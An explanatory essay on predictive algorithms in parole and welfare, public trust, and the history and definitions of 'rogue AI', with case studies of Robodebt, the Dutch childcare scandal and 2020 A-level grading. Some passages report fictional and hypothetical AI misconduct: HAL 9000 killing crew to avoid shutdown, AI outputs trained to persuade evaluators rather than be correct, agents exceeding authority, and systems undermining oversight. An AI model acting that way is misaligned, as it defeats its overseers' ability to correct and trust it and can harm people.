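# Public trust in AI decision-makers and the fear of rogue AI

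## What predictive algorithms decide and what it means to trust them

A predictive algorithm is a rule or trained model that uses data about a case to estimate an unknown or future fact. Banks use these estimates to decide on loans, hospitals to look for disease, employers to sort applications, and prisons and courts to judge who is likely to commit another crime. The person whose loan, diagnosis, job or liberty is at stake is called the decision subject.

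People worry that an algorithm will judge them wrongly or unfairly, and they worry that AI will escape human control. The second fear has a long history in fiction and the press. An AI system that acts against or outside what its makers and users authorised is usually called a rogue AI. The two fears call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because both involve a machine doing something to a person that the person did not want. Telling them apart requires some detail about what a predictive algorithm does.

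### From a record to a decision

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) breaks an algorithm into inputs, a computation and an output, such as a probability or a recommendation. For a parole score, the inputs are items from the prisoner's file, such as age at first arrest, past convictions and earlier breaches of parole. A common computation is logistic regression. Analysts take the files of people who left prison years ago, check who reoffended, and find the weights that best separate the reoffenders from the rest. For a new prisoner, the model multiplies each item by its weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability of reoffending with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 50%, and about −1.4 gives 20%.

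Prison services often turn the result into points and bands. US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN. According to NIJ, the Justice Department's research institute, it has 15 variables and separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending. The department sorts the scores into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

A prediction becomes a decision only when an institution sets a threshold above which it treats a case as positive. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that a threshold of 0 flags every case and a threshold of 1 flags none, so any choice in between trades false alarms against missed cases. They note that an investor may want few false alarms, while a cancer screening programme may accept many to avoid missing a tumour. For parole, a state has to decide how many people it is willing to hold to prevent one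 crime, which cannot be determined from the data.

Since 2024, Louisiana law has allowed only prisoners rated low risk by a scoring algorithm called TIGER to ask the parole board for release. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would have been eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told its reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

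### A thousand parole candidates

Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole, and 200 of them would reoffend if released. Suppose also that a score with a fixed threshold flags 70% of those 200 and clears 70% of the other 800.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The score flags 380 people, and 240 of them, or 63%, would not have reoffended. Most of those flagged are false alarms because 30% of the large group who would not reoffend is more people than 70% of the small group who would. The score is still informative, since a flagged prisoner has a 37% chance of reoffending and a cleared one about 10%. But it cannot identify which 140 of the 380 would reoffend. Experts made the same point to ProPublica about TIGER, saying that a tool may predict that 40 of 100 people will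 reoffend without being able to identify which 40.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The score is right in 700 cases out of 1,000, and a rule that released everybody would be right in 800. A state might still prefer the score, because using it would release 60 future reoffenders instead of all 200. Raising the threshold for a flag means fewer people are wrongly held but more reoffenders are released. If a higher threshold caught only half of the reoffenders but cleared 85% of the others, the number wrongly held would fall from 240 to 120, and the number of reoffenders released would rise from 60 to 100.

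The invented figures are close to real ones. In Louisiana, 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, according to state data that ProPublica cites, though a board had picked those people as good risks. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The invented score has an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN.

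An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. As *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* explains, one tool's low and high groups might reoffend at rates of 5% and 15%, another's at 10% and 50%, and both could have an AUC of 0.75. Calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens, is a separate property, and only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed measured it. In one of those two, a tool for predicting sexual offences forecast 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Most of the studies also left out the false positive rate, which is needed to fill in the cell with the 240.

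In the example, the model computed what its makers told it to compute and the institution applied the threshold it had chosen, so nothing malfunctioned. An example of a malfunction is the set of coding and specification errors that reviewers found in version 1.2 of PATTERN. NIJ describes how its consultants and the prison service's researchers corrected them in version 1.3. To go rogue, the parole score would have to act outside its authority, say by altering files or ordering releases without permission. Repairing the code or tightening control over the system would not help the 240. They need a better score, a different threshold, or a person with the power and time to look at their cases.

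### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The word "trust" appears often in research on public attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that the average paper used it more than 100 times, although only about a tenth were specifically about trust. They warn that authors often treat trust, attitude and acceptance as interchangeable.

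The standard definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. People can predict someone's behavior without trusting them. In the paper's example, employees know that their boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, so they keep quiet. People can also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative.

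In their model, ability, benevolence and integrity make a party trustworthy. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so someone may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with a customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Each can be missing while the others are present. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest but have no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake.

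Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to a party that seems to act "with volition", which a regression formula does not have. A formula can still have ability, but benevolence and integrity would have to belong to people, such as those who chose the items in a parole score, set its threshold and decided what a flag would lead to. Keith Nordyke, one of the creators of TIGER, told ProPublica that its purpose was to slow the "revolving door" by giving the prisoners at highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training. The 2024 law used the same score to cancel hearings. The score's ability to predict had not changed, but a prisoner had good reason to think differently about the intentions behind it. So when people tell a pollster that they distrust an algorithm, they may distrust its calculations or the government that uses it. People who fear rogue AI sometimes mean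 that the machine has intentions of its own.

Reliance is how far people follow an algorithm's output in practice, whatever they say about trusting it. Berger and colleagues cite some experiments in which people followed bad advice from AI and others in which they ignored good advice. Reliance also varies between colleagues. Before the 2024 law, some Louisiana board members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, while Tony Marabella, a former judge, gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and courses.

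Acceptance means agreeing that a given kind of system may be used for a given decision. Biały and colleagues define it more narrowly, as willingness to use AI. That definition suits a shopper choosing an app, but not a prisoner, who doesn't use TIGER, or a voter, who can approve or disapprove of it without ever seeing a score. Acceptance also depends as much on how an algorithm is used as on the algorithm itself. Keith Jones and two other former board members told ProPublica that they had no objection in principle to TIGER as one factor among many, but Jones questioned the version in which the score decides eligibility, asking, "Why have a parole board?"

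### Who is asking

People judge the same table of errors differently depending on their position, and for the decision subject the worst cell is the one with the 240. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken the classes the board asked for and had a clean disciplinary record when prison officials wrote that his moderate score had made him ineligible. He told ProPublica that it was "like walking into a brick wall". A score can also help a decision subject. According to LSU, the state university whose researchers helped build TIGER, Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years in part because TIGER rated him low risk.

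Professional users, such as parole board members, doctors and loan officers, are held responsible for their decisions, but some of their errors are more visible than others. If a released prisoner commits a violent crime, the public can see that the board made a mistake, but no one can identify a prisoner who was kept inside and would have done no harm. Leah Wang, a researcher on prison policy, told ProPublica that boards in many states have grown more cautious, partly because they fear a public backlash. Professionals may therefore welcome a score because it helps them defend a decision, whether or not it predicts well.

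Most people who answer surveys about AI are bystanders with no case before the system, and so are most voters. A bystander's answer may depend on whether they imagine being the prisoner or the prisoner's next victim.

### Four ways to combine a person and an algorithm

A hybrid decision system is one in which a person and an algorithm both contribute to the decision. In the simplest kind, the algorithm only advises. From 2018, Louisiana's parole board considered the score along with everything else and made its own decision. In 2021 it released Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record, after a warden praised his efforts and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. Nearly four years later, Allen was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. We can learn little from one success about how often the board was right to disregard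 a score, especially since most flagged people in the worked example would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

In the override arrangement, the algorithm's output becomes the decision unless a person changes it. Advice has no effect if the person does nothing, though the two arrangements can look the same on paper. A tired or hurried official therefore hands over more power under an override rule than under an advisory one.

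Berger and colleagues' tie-breaker keeps the judgments independent by having a person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person settles it. If H is a person's chance of being right and M is the machine's, the final decision has an HM + H(1−M)H + (1−H)MH chance of being right. When H and M are both 70%, this comes to 78.4%, and each case takes an average of 1.42 people. Applied to each group of parole candidates, the tie-breaker would cut the number wrongly held from 240 to about 173 and the number of reoffenders released from 60 to about 43.

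The calculation assumes that people and the machine err independently, but in practice they often make mistakes on the same cases. When the researchers tested the method on six existing datasets, including one with 1,000 defendants and their later arrests, it beat a majority vote of three people every time, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points. The machine alone was more accurate than the method in all six.

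Finally, an institution can automate the decision and allow an appeal. People then review only the disputed cases, which costs little, but the person affected has to notice the error, understand it and find the means to contest it. Appeals also correct errors in one direction only. Some of the 240 and some of the 140 will appeal, but the 60 people whom the score cleared by mistake have no reason to.

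Advice, override and tie-breaking all keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person can change the output or must approve it before it takes effect. An appeal comes afterwards. Louisiana's present system is a hybrid that fits none of the four neatly. The board still votes on prisoners with low scores, but it can do nothing for somebody in Alexander's position.

### Why distrust puzzled researchers

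Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies and found that simple statistical rules nearly always did at least as well as trained clinicians. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even rules that gave the relevant items equal weights, rather than carefully fitted ones, often beat the experts.

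In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with human judges and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. These results made preferring the human look like a mistake, and Sunstein and Gaffe ask why people would reject a more accurate way of answering a factual question. They add that preferring the human is a mistake only where the algorithm does perform better, and that even then there may be a good reason to want a human judge in a particular case.

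The finding is solid but limited. Grove and colleagues found a substantial advantage for formulas in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The research also compares ways of combining information that has already been collected, which can include an interviewer's ratings, so a person may still be needed to make the observations. Being better than an expert can also be a low standard. In the rearrest data that Berger and colleagues used, the machine was only slightly more accurate than the people.

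Many of the tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed were tested against new arrests or convictions, which depend on policing as well as on conduct. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate but that police arrest Black people for it more often. A score could therefore predict arrests very well and still overstate how differently the two groups behave. A prisoner might also accept that TIGER predicts better than the board did but still object that most of what it counts happened before he entered prison, so nothing he has done there can change it.

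## How the rogue machine entered fiction, science and the press

The fear that AI will escape human control is older than computers. In some stories and warnings, a machine turns against its makers because it wants something else, while in others it follows a mistaken instruction. The second problem can arise even with a parole score, which has no wishes of its own, because its makers can easily give it the wrong target.

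### Robots that rebel and robots that obey

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots are living workers that a factory makes from artificial tissue and sells for every kind of job, including soldiering. They feel nothing until a visitor who pities them persuades one of the factory's scientists to alter them. Some of the altered robots come to resent their masters, organise the rest and kill every human but one. The humans have made this rebellion easier by arming robots and sending them to war.

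Isaac Asimov was tired of such plots and called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots have three built-in laws. They may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction; they must obey orders unless that breaks the first law; and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. Things often go wrong because of how an order is worded. In "Runaround" (1942), an engineer on Mercury casually tells a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous spot. The makers have strengthened this robot's self-protection because it was expensive, so at a certain distance its drive to obey balances its drive to protect itself, and it runs in circles. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an angry man tells a robot to go lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical ones. That robot eventually turns on a human, but its makers had weakened its first law.

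In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy follow the first law so thoroughly that they quietly take the important decisions away from people, for humanity's good. People no longer govern themselves, even though the machines never revolt.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When they plan to disconnect it, it kills four of the five people on board. The film leaves the motive largely open. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, officials had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. This order conflicted with HAL's basic job of reporting accurately. That conflict is where HAL's trouble begins, and only its resistance to being switched off looks like rebellion.

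### Wiener's fast machine

The scientific version of the argument began with Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

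Wiener's main example was a checkers program from IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up weighted items, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, much as a parole score adds up items from a file. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the man who had written it.

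Given time, the programmer could still work out why the machine had made a particular move. Wiener worried that human criticism of a fast machine may arrive long after it could have helped, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits a wall before he can stop. People also need information, not only power, because an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the muscles no longer signal the body's position.

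He then turned to tales in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His military example is a machine trained on war games, because nobody could survive enough nuclear wars to train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

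The machines in Wiener's bottle factory have no desires, so this part of his argument also applies to ordinary predictive algorithms. If a state wants to know who will commit crimes but builds a score that predicts who will be arrested, it has given the algorithm what Wiener called a "colorful imitation" of its purpose. This mistake unfolds more slowly than the ones Wiener described, and a legislature has years to notice it.

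In a passage of the article that is closer to Čapek, Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and argued that nobody can have both completely. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He also took seriously the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener agreed that computers might get the upper hand, but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

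### Samuel's answer

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Except when it malfunctions, he argues, its output comes only from what people have put in. The machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

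This is a good answer to the passage about slaves. It is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, because there the owner did put in the instruction that ruins him. The remaining dispute is whether someone who writes the rules can foresee their consequences in time. Samuel's own program fits awkwardly with his position, since it learned to beat him using weights he had not chosen.

Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on an earlier Wiener paper, which attributed the danger of machines to human stupidity and not to any independent will. Samuel thought that conclusion still valid, but he wrote that the later Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that people who followed him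 were blaming the computer for man's failings. But Wiener's 1960 article mostly describes a human failing built into a fast machine. On that point the two men were closer than their tone suggests, and they disagreed partly about whom to blame.

Popular writers were less concerned with the distinction. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction as examples of one ancient fear. But the apprentice's broom floods the house by following an order, while the monster torments and destroys its maker.

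The argument about will also continues. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identified was over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a "digital mind".

### Judgments that should stay with people

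Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on different grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step toward automatic treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. He distinguished deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment that people acquire by living as human beings among others. He thought it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, a question raised by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.

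A more accurate score or a reliable off switch would not answer this objection. Even if a parole formula predicted perfectly and did only what the law allowed, Weizenbaum could still hold that a person should be accountable for keeping someone in prison. His argument is much weaker against a board that treats the score as one estimate among others and makes its own decision.

The weakness of this objection is that if the formula makes fewer errors, insisting on a human judge means more people stay in prison needlessly or become victims of crime. Weizenbaum treated the limit as moral and offered no way of weighing it against error rates. McCarthy, in a hostile review, complained that the book's moralising was vehement and vague. Still, someone who holds this objection can accept every comparison of experts with formulas and prefer a human judge without being wrong about the facts.

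### From a story to a category of risk

In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, experts were treating "rogue AI" as a separate category in their warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, formally defined the term in a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive pressure and accidents in organisations. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase "loss of control".

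| Source | Term | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Potentially rogue AI | An autonomous system that "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to much of humanity | The ability to do such harm, even if it has done none |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | "The problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than we are" | An AI more intelligent than people |
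| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control | AI systems "coming to operate outside of anyone's control" | That regaining control is impossible or extremely costly |

None of the three mentions a will, so Samuel's reply to Wiener does not answer them. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that it is conscious. Bengio's blog post includes a story similar to the monkey's paw, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because nobody had made clear enough what counted as harm. The safety report calls the general problem goal misspecification, meaning that the goal a developer gives a system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In one experiment it describes, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that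 an answer was correct but no better at giving correct answers.

The definitions differ on whether a disaster that people cause on purpose counts as rogue AI. Bengio's simplest route to a rogue AI is a person building one in order to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that malicious use, because they define rogue AI as a problem whose cause lies within the system.

All three definitions are also very strict. An AI agent that exceeded its authority on a company's computers and was then shut down would be rogue in the everyday sense but would meet none of them. The safety report, published before the AI agent incidents of later that year, expressly separates loss of control from the unintended behaviour of present systems. European regulators chose a less strict definition. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the EU's code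 of practice for general-purpose models refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as losing control of AI, which matters for decisions like parole. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control wears away. Their report's section on loss of control covers only the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" depicts the passive kind. There is a faint version of it in Louisiana, where the legislature made eligibility to ask for parole depend on a score. The legislature can repeal that law, so it has not lost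 control in any of these senses. But voters who say that people are handing too much control to AI may be thinking of something like the Louisiana law rather than a rebellious machine.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the safety report, some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate with many bold and poorly supported claims, according to *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary by their research group, Human-IST. Their criticism of the published arguments does not show that the risk is small.

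### Counting the rogue machine in newspapers

Counts of news coverage by several research teams mostly contradict the complaint that journalists are obsessed with "killer robots". The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists make this complaint in private.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed. One of the concerns was "loss of control", with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator*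 films, as an example.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, but its share of articles about AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, and AI coverage as a whole had risen steeply from 2009. Some journalists were reporting scientists' own worries. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

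The labels are rough. Mentions were rare, so a paragraph counted if even one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two ticks removed these errors but also lost 41% of the paragraphs that did express the concern. A constant error rate would not by itself produce a rising trend, but with so few mentions the size of the increase is uncertain.

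The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). These figures cover every kind of AI risk, so they don't specifically measure interest in rogue machines.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the AI harms described in the news by type. They collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news sites in six countries, and used the language model GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms. Its labels agreed well with their own on a sample of 300. They found that 12,385 articles described at least one harm. The American articles among these are broken down by type of harm below, and an article could count under several types.

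| Type of risk | Share of US articles describing a harm |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |

The last row covers ordinary breakdowns as well as rogue AI. In that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems and weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and losing control of civilisation. The share for rogue AI alone must therefore be below 20%, and unfair treatment probably gets more coverage. On unfair treatment, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and right-leaning ones on chatbots biased against conservatives. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles, so it represents free outlets better than the *Journal*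 or the *Times*.

Other studies find that press coverage is wary but not apocalyptic. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to present uses than to speculative futures. However, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about danger and risk made up a larger share of coverage after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

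Counts like these show which concerns editors printed and when each became common. The results depend heavily on whether one counts articles or measures their share of AI coverage. If loss of control stays at the same share of AI articles while the number of AI articles rises tenfold, readers see the idea ten times as often. Counts also barely distinguish articles that ridicule killer robots from those that warn of them.

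Inferring public fear from print is harder still. Jim Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines to study how alarmist wording contributes to negative public perceptions of AI, and *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from headlines that present AI as autonomous and opaque. Headlines show how alarming the wording was, but not whether readers believed it or were already afraid. Fast and Horvitz partly checked this by training a classifier on their *Times* paragraphs and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there too, so the trend was not limited to one newspaper. But people who post about AI on Reddit are not typical of the public, and they also read the news, so the matching trends cannot show whether the press led opinion or followed it.

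## Predictive systems that harmed people while working as designed

Newspapers also reported real cases, and in several of the largest the software worked as designed. Governments eventually withdrew the calculations behind Australian welfare debts, Dutch fraud checks and English exam grades. An American risk score stayed in use while experts argued over what would make it fair. A court has not yet decided whether a popular hiring tool harmed anyone.

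### Debts from an average

Australia pays working-age benefits fortnightly and reduces the payment when a person earns money in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The tax records often gave only a total for the year, so the department estimated each fortnight's earnings by dividing the total evenly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that this "income averaging" neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

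A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight. They then lose the job and claim benefit for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, which wrongly attributes $13,000 of undeclared income to the months without work. At invented rates of $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, the person would be given a debt of $5,850 that they do not owe.

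Averaging is exact for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging also usually overstates what people earned while claiming benefits, because they claim when they are earning least.

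The department asked people to explain the mismatch, and if they could not produce payslips, some of them years old, it used the average. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the total at $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

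The fault was public knowledge long before the inquiry. Recipients complained, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy criticism. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, in ANU Reporter, quotes him recalling that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". An appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against the method in individual cases, but the government kept raising debts on averages alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

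People objected to the arithmetic and to having to prove their innocence to a government that had made the mistake. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's finding that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Wiener had worried that human criticism of a fast machine would come too late to help, but in Australia heavy criticism came within two years of the first pilot. Ministers and officials who could have stopped the calculation at any time left it running for almost three more years.

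### Suspicion by nationality

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. The authority chose which claims to check using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including nationality.

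A model trained in this way can reproduce the habits of the officials who did the earlier checks. If they checked foreign parents' files more closely, they would have found more mistakes there, and the model would have learned that foreign parents make more mistakes. In Dutch News (2021), Amnesty's researchers also criticise generalising the behaviour of some individuals to everyone who seems to share their ethnicity. A parent with correct paperwork could raise this objection even if nationality did improve the predictions.

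As BTW Media stresses, selecting a file for its high score was a separate step from deciding it. An official reviewed each file the model selected, but had no explanation of why the score was high. For years the tax authority also demanded the whole allowance back over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the practice. Even a perfectly accurate model would have ruined families under those rules, because the errors it correctly found would have led to full repayment. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros.

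Two members of parliament, a lawyer for some of the parents, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered the affair over several years. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. The data protection authority had already ruled on the use of nationality, finding that the tax authority still held second nationalities for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, four years after it should have deleted them, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the tax authority removed the data from the model and had deleted it from its system by mid-2020. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

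It is uncertain how much of the harm came from the model. The regulator found unlawful uses of nationality in several separate processes, including manual selection, and BTW Media warns against treating those findings as a claim about every family's file. Removing one indicator also left the wider practice in place. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the regulator's annual report for 2023 found "very little has changed" in government use of discriminatory algorithms. In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis altogether, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

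### Grades from a school's past

When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, the government cancelled A levels, the exams that decide university places. Schools instead sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked their students in each subject. Dickens's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* reports that the teachers' grades were about 12 percentage points higher than the 2019 results. Ofqual, the exam regulator, meant to prevent a jump of that size.

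For each school and subject, its model started from the grades of previous years. It adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If a school's record implied two A grades among 20 chemistry students, the top two got them, even if the teacher had put down six students for an A. The teachers' own grades counted mainly in very small classes, which had too few past results to be a guide. Private schools have more of these classes, so they gained from the exception.

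Students received their results on 13 August. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that the process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%. Some of the lowered grades were right, since the teachers had been optimistic on average. But the model had no information about which students deserved the higher grades their teachers had given them. A gifted student at a school that had not produced a top grade for years had little chance of getting one, and had no exam to prove the model wrong. The parole score in the worked example has the same limitation.

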